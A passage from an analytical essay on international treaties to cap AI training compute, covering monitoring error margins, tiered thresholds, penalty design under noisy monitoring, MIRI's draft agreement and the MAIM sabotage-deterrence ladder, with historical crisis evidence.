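The monitoring state could provide the margin instead. It might complain only when its estimate exceeded twice the limit, so that developers could use everything the agreement allowed. The same assumptions give these chances of an accusation:

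| True size of the run | If the state accuses at the limit | If it accuses at twice the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Half the limit | 2.5% | 0.004% |
| At the limit | 50% | 2.5% |
| Twice the limit | 97.5% | 50% |
| Four times the limit | Almost 100% | 97.5% |

An honest developer working right at the limit is now fairly safe, but a violator at exactly twice the limit escapes half the time, and a violator at 1.5 times the limit escapes about 79% of the time.

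This kind of margin also works only while developers ignore it. Once they learn that nobody complains below 2 × 10^24 FLOP, some will plan runs of 1.9 × 10^24. Those runs will look like breaches nearly half the time, just as runs planned slightly below the original limit would have. American officials saw this danger in nuclear testing, where they tolerated slight breaches but refused to say how large a breach they would tolerate. But if the margin is secret, a rival can't tell whether an excess will be tolerated or bring an accusation.

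Putting most of the margin on the developer's side is safer. Each government could, for example, forbid its own companies to plan runs above half the international limit and deal with small excesses itself. Foreign governments would still treat only runs above the full limit as breaches. Companies would plan runs right up to the domestic limit, but an accidental overrun of 5% or 10% would still be far below the international one. This depends on governments enforcing a rule that holds back their own companies, and a rival would probably want to see the rule in law before relying on it.

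### More lines to argue about

Scher and colleagues write that numerical caps prevent disputes over how to interpret qualitative language, and they cite the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests as a precedent. But the long argument over Soviet tests was about whether they had exceeded that limit, a factual question that can't be settled by making the limit numerical.

MIRI's draft creates several such arguments because it sets three thresholds for training, another for cluster size, and a list of approved techniques. In an emergency, the head of the technical body can also change the thresholds immediately, so a training run that was legal when it started could become illegal before it finished. The change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both approve it.

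Most disputes about the lower tiers should matter less, because a late declaration of a run of 2 × 10^22 FLOP is not much of a reason for war. Thresholds that carry clearly different duties should also be easier to tell apart than the identical crossroads on Schelling's map. But the draft's presumption about superintelligence undermines this advantage. Negotiators would do well to confine it to large or deliberate violations of the top limit.

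The lower lines are also much harder to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can reliably pick out data centres with about 10,000 H100s or more, mainly by their heavy cooling equipment, which smaller centres don't need. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary outdoor cooling units. That container could pass 10^22 FLOP in 28 hours and reach 10^24 in four months, so a rival has little hope of noticing an undeclared run in the lower part of the middle tier. Koopmanschap and Barten think around a million of the world's 20 million or so advanced AI chips may be unaccounted for, enough to fill many such containers.

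Dishonest governments might not declare their medium-sized runs, so a long list of declared runs could give a false impression of openness. But hidden chips would also be a problem for a bright line at 10^24, which would produce no list of declared runs.

### Will the middle tier become the norm?

Critics of tiers can point to Iran, where enrichment to 20% stopped alarming people once Iran had reached 60%. Developers might similarly treat the middle tier as normal and train models close to its upper limit. Officials who had approved 50 runs at 8 × 10^23 FLOP might find it hard to see why a run at 1.1 × 10^24 was so dangerous.

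How likely this is depends partly on what happens when officials do nothing. MIRI's draft requires written approval from both countries. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same thresholds but lets a run go ahead if the international agency doesn't respond within 30 days, a deadline the agency can extend as often as it likes. Treating silence as consent prevents officials from blocking work through delay, but it also makes permission the default and leaves room to argue about whether the deadline has passed. Written approval is better evidence that both countries accepted a run.

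However, the signature gives each country a veto. If the United States refused several Chinese runs, China could refuse American ones in return, and before long neither country would be training anything above 10^22 FLOP, making the bottom of the middle tier a new, lower bright line. Negotiators could reduce this risk by listing the permitted reasons for refusal and sending contested cases to the technical body.

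Unlike a company with an approved run, Iran moved from one level to the next without anyone's consent, and it had withdrawn from the extra inspections by the time it reached 60%. A developer in MIRI's middle tier remains under inspection, so it can't gradually pass the top limit without someone on the site noticing. The comparison with Iran is more worrying for the licensing schemes of Aguirre and *A Narrow Path*, where companies would need enormous data centres to work near 10^27 FLOP and would have strong commercial reasons to ask for a higher limit.

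### What inspectors would gain

Tests on models from medium-sized runs would show whether the cap still limited ability as much as it had at the start. According to Barnett, estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given ability falls range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. Under MIRI's draft, the technical body could test models trained in the middle tier. If a new model trained with 10^23 FLOP matched an older one that had taken 3 × 10^23, the body would have evidence of progress despite the research ban. It could then propose a lower cap before anyone built something dangerous. If the agreement had only a bright line, nobody would be required to hand over that evidence.

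Declared runs would also let each country calibrate its outside estimates against the inspectors' figures. If individual estimates were within a factor of two, 20 comparisons would determine the average error to within a factor of 2^(1/√20), or about 1.17. The companion treaty draft would lose much of this benefit, because its agency would keep information about declared runs to itself unless it found a violation. Under MIRI's draft, both the United States and China would receive the information.

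Accidental breaches of the top limit should become rare, because inspectors can question a plan that leaves no room for a hardware fault. A small laboratory or a careless team at a large company could still cross the lower limit by mistake, since 10,000 H100s reach 10^22 FLOP in about 17 minutes. The sensible response is a late filing and perhaps a fine.

Tiers could also help governments relax an agreement. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that it is still unclear under what conditions the limits should end. With a single ban, governments would have to keep it, abandon it, or argue for a new threshold. With a middle tier, they could first move one kind of training from prohibited to supervised, and prohibit it again if inspectors found a problem.

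## Should responses to a breach climb in steps, and should they be announced?

Even with carefully designed tiers, one government will sometimes believe that the other has exceeded the top limit. The simplest penalty would be for both sides to stop complying permanently after any apparent breach, which game theorists call a grim trigger. It deters cheating as strongly as the threat of losing the agreement can, and with perfect monitoring nobody would ever have to carry it out.

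Monitoring errors ruin it, because a false alarm ends the agreement. In the earlier example, a country that does 20 honest runs a year at half the limit has about a 40% chance each year of at least one false alarm. If the two governments review compliance once a year, then counting only that country's runs, the agreement will last an average of 1 ÷ 0.4, or 2.5, years and have about an 8% chance of surviving five reviews. If both countries train at that rate, the yearly chance that at least one of them faces a false accusation rises to 1 − 0.6², or 64%, and the agreement's average life falls to about 19 months.

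### Punishing a rival who may be innocent

The economists Edward Green and Robert Porter analysed the same problem in 1984, for firms that secretly agree to restrict output. Each firm in their model can see the market price but not what the others produce. The price falls if a firm cheats, but also if customers buy less for other reasons. The firms therefore agree on a trigger price. When the market price drops below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed number of periods, then cooperate again.

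In equilibrium, no firm in this model cheats, so every price war results from weak demand, and every firm knows it. They start price wars anyway, because cheating would be profitable if low prices went unpunished. A government that followed the same logic would sometimes have to punish a rival it believed to be innocent, which would be hard to explain to its own public and even harder to explain to the rival.

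The political scientist George Downs and the statistician David Rocke applied this kind of reasoning to arms control. In their work on tacit bargaining, each state can only roughly estimate the other's weapons, so a state that matches every apparent increase can start an arms race over a measurement error. In *Optimal Imperfection?* (1995), they argued, mainly about trade agreements, that the best penalty is often mild enough that a government under exceptional domestic pressure can break a rule, accept the punishment and return to compliance.

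The drawback of a mild penalty is that it makes cheating cheaper. Suppose an accusation brings a suspension of T years, after which both sides go back to the agreement. Let v be the value to a state of one year of the agreement. Let a be the chance of an accusation in an honest year, and c the chance in a year when the state adds one forbidden run. A patient state has no reason to cheat if its one-off gain is less than

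(c − a) × T × v ÷ (1 + aT)

The bracket at the start is how much cheating raises the risk of suspension. The rest is the value lost in a suspension, which is T years of the agreement at its average yearly value. That average is lower than v because false alarms interrupt the agreement too.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, give scores that can illustrate the size of the gain from cheating. On the usual view of the race, each state gets 3 if neither races to build the most powerful AI, 2 if both do, and 4 if it races alone. Racing alone therefore gains a state 1 over mutual restraint. A year of mutual restraint is also worth 1 more than a year in which both race, so the gain from cheating equals v. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put little weight on the exact numbers and go on to argue that the real race doesn't have this structure.

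The next table uses the same measurement errors as before and assumes 20 honest runs a year at half the limit. It shows the largest gain each rule would deter, as a multiple of v.

| Accuse when the estimate exceeds | Suspension | Share of time in force | Gain deterred, run at twice the limit | Gain deterred, run at 1.5 times the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The limit | 1 year | 71% | 0.42 | 0.37 |
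| The limit | 5 years | 33% | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Twice the limit | 1 year | 99.9% | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| Twice the limit | 5 years | 99.6% | 2.5 | 1.0 |

A government that accuses at the limit doesn't quite deter a gain of v, even with five-year suspensions, and the agreement is in force only a third of the time. Longer suspensions hardly help. No suspension can deter a gain above about 1.5 times v under this rule, because false alarms interrupt the agreement so often that it isn't worth much to either side.

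Waiting to accuse until the estimate passes twice the limit almost eliminates false alarms, but with a one-year suspension it also weakens deterrence against a run at 1.5 times the limit. Such a run is worthwhile if the gain exceeds about a fifth of v, compared with more than a third under the stricter rule. A five-year suspension closes that gap. On these numbers, the best policy is to accuse only when the estimate is far above the limit and then impose a fairly long suspension, provided that honest developers don't use up the tolerance by training closer to the limit.

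People who play such games for money seem to arrive at something similar. Drew Fudenberg, David Rand and Anna Dreber (2012) had volunteers play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Games lasted about eight rounds on average. In the main version, the computer reversed one choice in eight, and players could see their partner's actual move but not the intended one. Where the rewards made cooperation sustainable, the successful strategies did not punish a first defection, and many returned to cooperation after a punishment.

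All this assumes that there will be another round. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a race to build AI as capable as people may not offer one. In a nuclear standoff, let V be the prize for a successful first strike, π the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, D the damage from retaliation and I the cost of the attempt. Striking first is worthwhile only if V is greater than

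(I + (1 − π) × D) ÷ π

With D at 100 and I at 1, V must exceed 102 if the strike has an even chance of success, and 910 if its chance is one in ten. So fear of retaliation deters well when a disarming strike is unlikely to succeed. In the model's AI race, the loser can't threaten comparable retaliation. If the leader builds a system it can control, it dominates the loser completely, and if it loses control, both suffer.

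If that is right, no later penalty will deter a state that is about to succeed, and its rivals have to act earlier. But a training run slightly above 10^24 FLOP is unlikely to bring a state to that point, since developers have already trained models with several hundred times as much compute. Repeated-game reasoning therefore applies much better to ordinary breaches of a low cap than to a dash for superintelligence.

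The firms in Green and Porter's model also could not inspect each other. Governments can respond to an alarm by gathering better evidence before they punish anyone. In the earlier example, with one real violation per decade, only about one accusation in six was right. If inspectors then judged both the guilty and the innocent correctly 95% of the time, about four in five of the accusations they upheld would be right.

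### Who decides under MIRI's draft?

Under MIRI's draft agreement, responses to a breach escalate from questions to force. The agreement's Executive Council, whose only initial members are the United States and China, decides by consensus.

| Step | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | The accused acknowledges the complaint within 36 hours and explains itself within five days. | Any party can begin this alone. |
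| Challenge inspection | The host opens the suspected site within 24 hours of the decision. A country faces at most 20 of these a year. | The United States and China must both agree. |
| Finding and sanctions | The Council can demand extra monitoring or the surrender of chips, call for sanctions, or recommend disruption. | The United States and China must both agree. |
| Disruption | A state acts to stop the project and publishes its reasons and its conditions for stopping. | Any party can act on its own judgement. The Council reviews the action later. |

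This works well enough if the suspect is a third country, because the two strongest members can decide together. But if China suspects the United States, the United States can veto both the inspection and any finding against it, and China can do the same when it is the suspect. Disruption is the only step after consultation that the accused can't block. A government with a serious suspicion could therefore have to choose between doing nothing and attacking.

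Scher and colleagues modelled the inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the convention has nearly the opposite voting rule. Its challenge inspections go ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote within 12 hours to stop them. MIRI's draft could similarly let either member order an inspection of the other, within the annual limit. Members might still not use the easier procedure, since no state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

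The draft allows disruption only if there is "credible evidence" that somebody is trying to build superintelligence, and only if the action is necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in emergencies, the state must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the United Nations Security Council. But the draft also presumes that unauthorised training above the limits aims at superintelligence. An accuser could combine this presumption with the emergency exception to claim a right to attack over a 5% overrun.

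The later review offers little protection, because the United States or China could veto a finding against its own attack. The other parties also promise not to retaliate against "measured" actions that meet the draft's conditions, but a government that had just lost a data centre would almost certainly say the attack hadn't met them.

Scher and colleagues reply that states will defend themselves whatever a treaty says, so it is better to write down when they may act and what they must publish. Publishing the conditions for stopping an attack is better than attacking without explanation, because the accused state then knows how to end it. But the clause is much easier to defend if the earlier steps work between the two countries that matter most.

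Those steps may also be too slow. An accused government has five days to explain itself and another day to admit inspectors, so inspectors would arrive on the sixth day at the earliest. At MIRI's assumed speed, about 2,000 H100s can perform 10^24 FLOP in that time. A larger hidden cluster could start a run of that size on the day of the complaint and finish before inspectors arrived. Negotiators could require the accused to switch off the suspected cluster during the inquiry, with someone from the accusing side watching, though an innocent developer would lose about a week.

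### The ladder in *Superintelligence Strategy*

Another scheme starts with the threat of sabotage. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, and hope that agreements will follow. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, and Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google. The three argue that states will sabotage a rival's AI project before they let that rival gain permanent dominance. If every state knows this, none should expect a bid for dominance to succeed.

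The ladder starts with espionage, which a state uses to learn what its rival is doing. It then climbs through covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres, and ends with wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI.

In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis, who also worked on MIRI's draft agreement, gives three reasons for escalating in steps. A limited first step gives the other side a chance to back down. The attacker doesn't know in advance how much pressure it needs, and a mild step may be enough. Taking several steps can also convince a sceptical rival that the attacker is serious.

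Abecassis also points out that most of the ladder is deterrence by denial, which discourages a project by making it likely to fail. Near the top, attacks on unrelated targets are deterrence by punishment, which aims to leave the rival worse off even if its project succeeds. Strategists often regard denial as more stable. But Abecassis doubts that sabotage could do more than delay a determined state, and a state that expects only delay has less reason to stop. Its rivals would then have to rely more on punishment, the dangerous part of the ladder.

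Despite its name, MAIM works differently from the nuclear standoff of mutual assured destruction. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) stresses that governments would sabotage a rival's project before it was completed, not in revenge for an attack, and compares this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Acting early answers critics who ask how anyone could retaliate against a superintelligence, but it also means that governments would act on forecasts.

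### Does MAIM have a red line?

Abecassis thinks MAIM's main fault is that it lacks a clear limit that outsiders can monitor. The obvious candidate for such a limit is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human direction. He objects that this is about the latest point at which anyone could respond, and that laboratories will approach it gradually. A model that is good at ordinary programming is probably also good at AI research, and even its developers can't predict exactly how good it will be.

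He also finds a circular argument in *Superintelligence Strategy*, which claims that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections. A state can't convincingly threaten to respond to a crossing that it can't detect, and it would need the inspections to detect one. The MIRI essay therefore recommends drawing much earlier lines, around the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Rivals could detect these crossings far more easily, though earlier lines would mean giving up some benefits of advanced AI. A compute cap with registered chips, such as MIRI's, follows the same reasoning.

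Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM does name a red line, the recursion. In their view, by most projections it would take months or years to produce superintelligence, long enough for rivals to intervene. If it proved faster, the same inspections could support earlier lines. They add that deterrence has never needed exact limits. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. Courts apply inexact standards such as "reasonable". States could start with a loose limit and clarify it through continuing talks.

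The power grid is weak evidence, because rivals may have left it alone for many reasons. The United States is vague about how much damage to the grid would bring a response, but everyone would notice a national blackout, whereas research without human direction would be much harder to see from outside. Doubt about whether an offence has happened is harder to tolerate than doubt about its size. Courts also apply vague words, but they do so after hearing evidence from both sides, while a government considering sabotage would be judging its own case.

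In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence stable, including unmistakable attacks, a known attacker and near-certain retaliation. They judge that AI clearly lacks four of these and may lack the others. Hendrycks and Khoja consider this the wrong test because MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation and because sabotage can delay a project even if nobody knows who did it.

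That last reply conflicts with their claim that, if talks fail, "early escalations themselves act as a message that a line has been crossed". Anonymous sabotage can slow a project, but it can't convey much of a message. The victim may blame a software fault, a criminal or the wrong country, and even if it guesses the culprit, it may not know which of its projects prompted the attack. A state that wants its first step to show where the limit is has to admit responsibility, at least privately, and that makes retaliation easier.

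Wildeford and Delaney also ask why the threat of retaliation wouldn't deter the sabotage itself. They cite the 2018 American nuclear posture review, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Hendrycks and Khoja use much the same American threat as proof that ambiguous threats deter. If they do, China should hesitate to sabotage an American data centre, and the first few steps of MAIM's ladder would look riskier than their low place on it suggests.

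Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND doubt that the threat of sabotage would change a rival's decision. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, they argue that a state loses about as much by halting its own programme as by having a rival sabotage it. If so, the state may as well continue and hope to avoid sabotage. They also worry about premature attacks based on poor intelligence, and call the threat "unilateral and coercive".

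Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the bid for dominance is itself the aggression, and that bad intelligence would be dangerous in a race with or without MAIM. They also think the threat has some value if the race continues, because the leader would have to spend money protecting its projects and might choose less alarming methods. These points are fair, but they don't address what a state would lose by complying. For a threat to work, a state must be better off if it complies. A threat of sabotage alone doesn't assure a state of that, but an agreement could, by letting each country keep running its existing models and by limiting its rival too.

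AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that MAIM depends on governments watching each other's progress, and that its supporters underestimate how hard this is. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that nobody can count AI capabilities as they count planes or missiles, so rivals will probably judge the balance of power differently. A government may also enter a confrontation without knowing that hidden cyberattacks have already weakened it, and then both sides may expect to win. Their point is about AI rivalry in general, but it applies directly to covert sabotage, which works best when the victim doesn't notice. They add that AI systems arguably already contribute so much to AI engineering that the early stages of a feedback loop are visible. If so, laboratories are already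 moving gradually towards "fully autonomous" research.

### Does a mild first step calm a crisis?

The strategist Herman Kahn made the ladder a standard image of escalation in *On Escalation* (1965). His ladder had 44 rungs, from an "ostensible crisis" to "spasm or insensate war". He divided them with six thresholds, including the first use of nuclear weapons and the first attack on a superpower's homeland, so his graduated scheme also contained several bright lines. He offered the ladder as a metaphor and expected that states might skip rungs or climb down.

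Two governments may also rank the steps differently. Hendrycks and colleagues place a cyberattack below a missile strike, but a government that depends on one data centre for its military intelligence might consider a cyberattack that ruined that centre much worse than a missile strike on an empty one. An attacker could therefore take a step that its victim considers far more severe than the attacker intended.

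Measured responses have some historical support. In 1988 the political scientist Paul Huth published a study of 58 crises between 1885 and 1984 in which one state tried to protect another from attack. The defenders succeeded more often when they matched the attacker's military moves without going much beyond them, and when they bargained firmly but left room for compromise. Other scholars have disputed how Huth chose and classified his cases. The attackers in his study also made their threats with armies that everyone could see, so defenders knew what they had to match.

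The Cuban missile crisis is the usual example of a mild step that worked. Kennedy considered bombing the missile sites but began with a naval blockade, which left Khrushchev time to turn his ships around. Four days after it took effect, Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles. In return, the United States promised not to invade Cuba and secretly promised to withdraw its missiles from Turkey.

But those four days were dangerous. On 27 October Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American reconnaissance plane without Moscow's permission. On the same day American ships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The slower response gave both leaders time to find a way out, but it also prolonged the risk that their subordinates would start a war by accident.

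Gradual pressure failed in Vietnam. From March 1965 the United States bombed the North in slowly increasing stages, hoping that its leaders would give up before the worst came. Sigma II, a Pentagon war game held in September 1964, had suggested that this wouldn't work. The North dispersed its supplies, built strong air defences and kept fighting, and President Johnson ended the campaign after more than three and a half years. Many American officers concluded that the gradual approach had signalled weak resolve. The political scientist Robert Pape has argued that heavier bombing would also have failed, because at that stage the war in the South needed few supplies that bombing could stop. On his account, even the last step wasn't frightening enough to make the North give up, so a larger first step wouldn't have helped.

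Evidence about cyberattacks is more relevant to the lower part of MAIM's ladder. Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Maness catalogued 192 cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2014 and found only about one in 20 produced a visible concession. Survey experiments by Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider (2019) found Americans much less willing to retaliate with force for a cyberattack than for a conventional attack with the same effects. It seems that small digital attacks seldom start wars or change what a rival does. Both findings concern attacks on targets less important than a project that might decide the balance of power.

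Schneider later ran a large war game with Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer. They divided 580 players into teams that acted as the leaders of a fictional state in a crisis between nuclear powers. Some teams learned that they could disable the rival's nuclear command systems by cyberattack, some that their own systems were vulnerable, and some both or neither. Teams with the secret cyber weapon posed the greater danger because they were overconfident and more willing to attack the rival's nuclear forces. Vulnerable teams did not rush to use nuclear weapons first. If real governments behave the same way, a state that trusts its ability to sabotage a rival's AI may be more dangerous than one that fears sabotage.

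Abecassis has also watched people play two tabletop exercises about AI crises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*. Players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other covertly, and both kept developing AI, but more slowly. He had not yet seen development stop, even after physical strikes. The MIRI essay doesn't give the number of games and describes the sample as small, and players may take more risks than presidents because they face no real losses. Still, the exercises suggest that sabotage on the lower rungs could become routine without starting a war or stopping AI development.

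Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, is more hopeful about gradual steps. He expects China to begin with cyberattacks and small acts of sabotage, which would show the Americans where its limits were and leave time to negotiate. He puts the chance that China would see American superintelligence as a mortal threat at about 70%, the chance that it would then act at 60%, and the chance that the United States would back down at 60%. Multiplied together, these give about a 25% chance that all three happen. That is one analyst's guess, though he takes the idea of deterrence seriously.

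When most alarms are false, a government's first response will usually fall on an innocent project, so it matters how mild that response is. A question or an inspection does an innocent developer little harm and may clear it. Covert sabotage gives an innocent government a real grievance and a reason to hit back, so it could start a fight. MIRI's first two steps are therefore much better than any form of sabotage, if negotiators can remove the veto from the second. Espionage is also mild enough, as long as it only gathers information.

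### What should governments announce?

Developers and their governments need to know where the limit lies, how inspectors count FLOP, and what evidence will lead to a complaint, because they can't comply with a rule they have to guess. The deadlines for replying and admitting inspectors should be public for the same reason, and because an accused government might otherwise mistake a routine inquiry for the start of an attack. Publishing the deadlines also makes it easier for the accuser to wait, because waiting no longer looks weak.

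The case for announcing force in advance is much weaker. A leader who promised to attack at 10^24 FLOP would set the same commitment trap that Kennedy set for himself over Cuba, and the evidence of a breach could easily be wrong. Leaders can say that the last steps exist but leave them open. The continuing dialogue that Hendrycks and Khoja propose would help, because officials can be more specific in private than in public. Iran diluted some of its 60% enriched uranium after private warnings, although nobody had published a limit on that stockpile.

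Secrecy also limits what a state can announce. If it reveals how it would sabotage a data centre, its rival can fix the weakness, but if it reveals nothing, the rival may reasonably doubt that it is capable of sabotage. Missiles and aircraft don't have this problem because everyone already knows about them. A state that wants to make a believable public threat will therefore tend to threaten physical attack, the response most likely to start a war.
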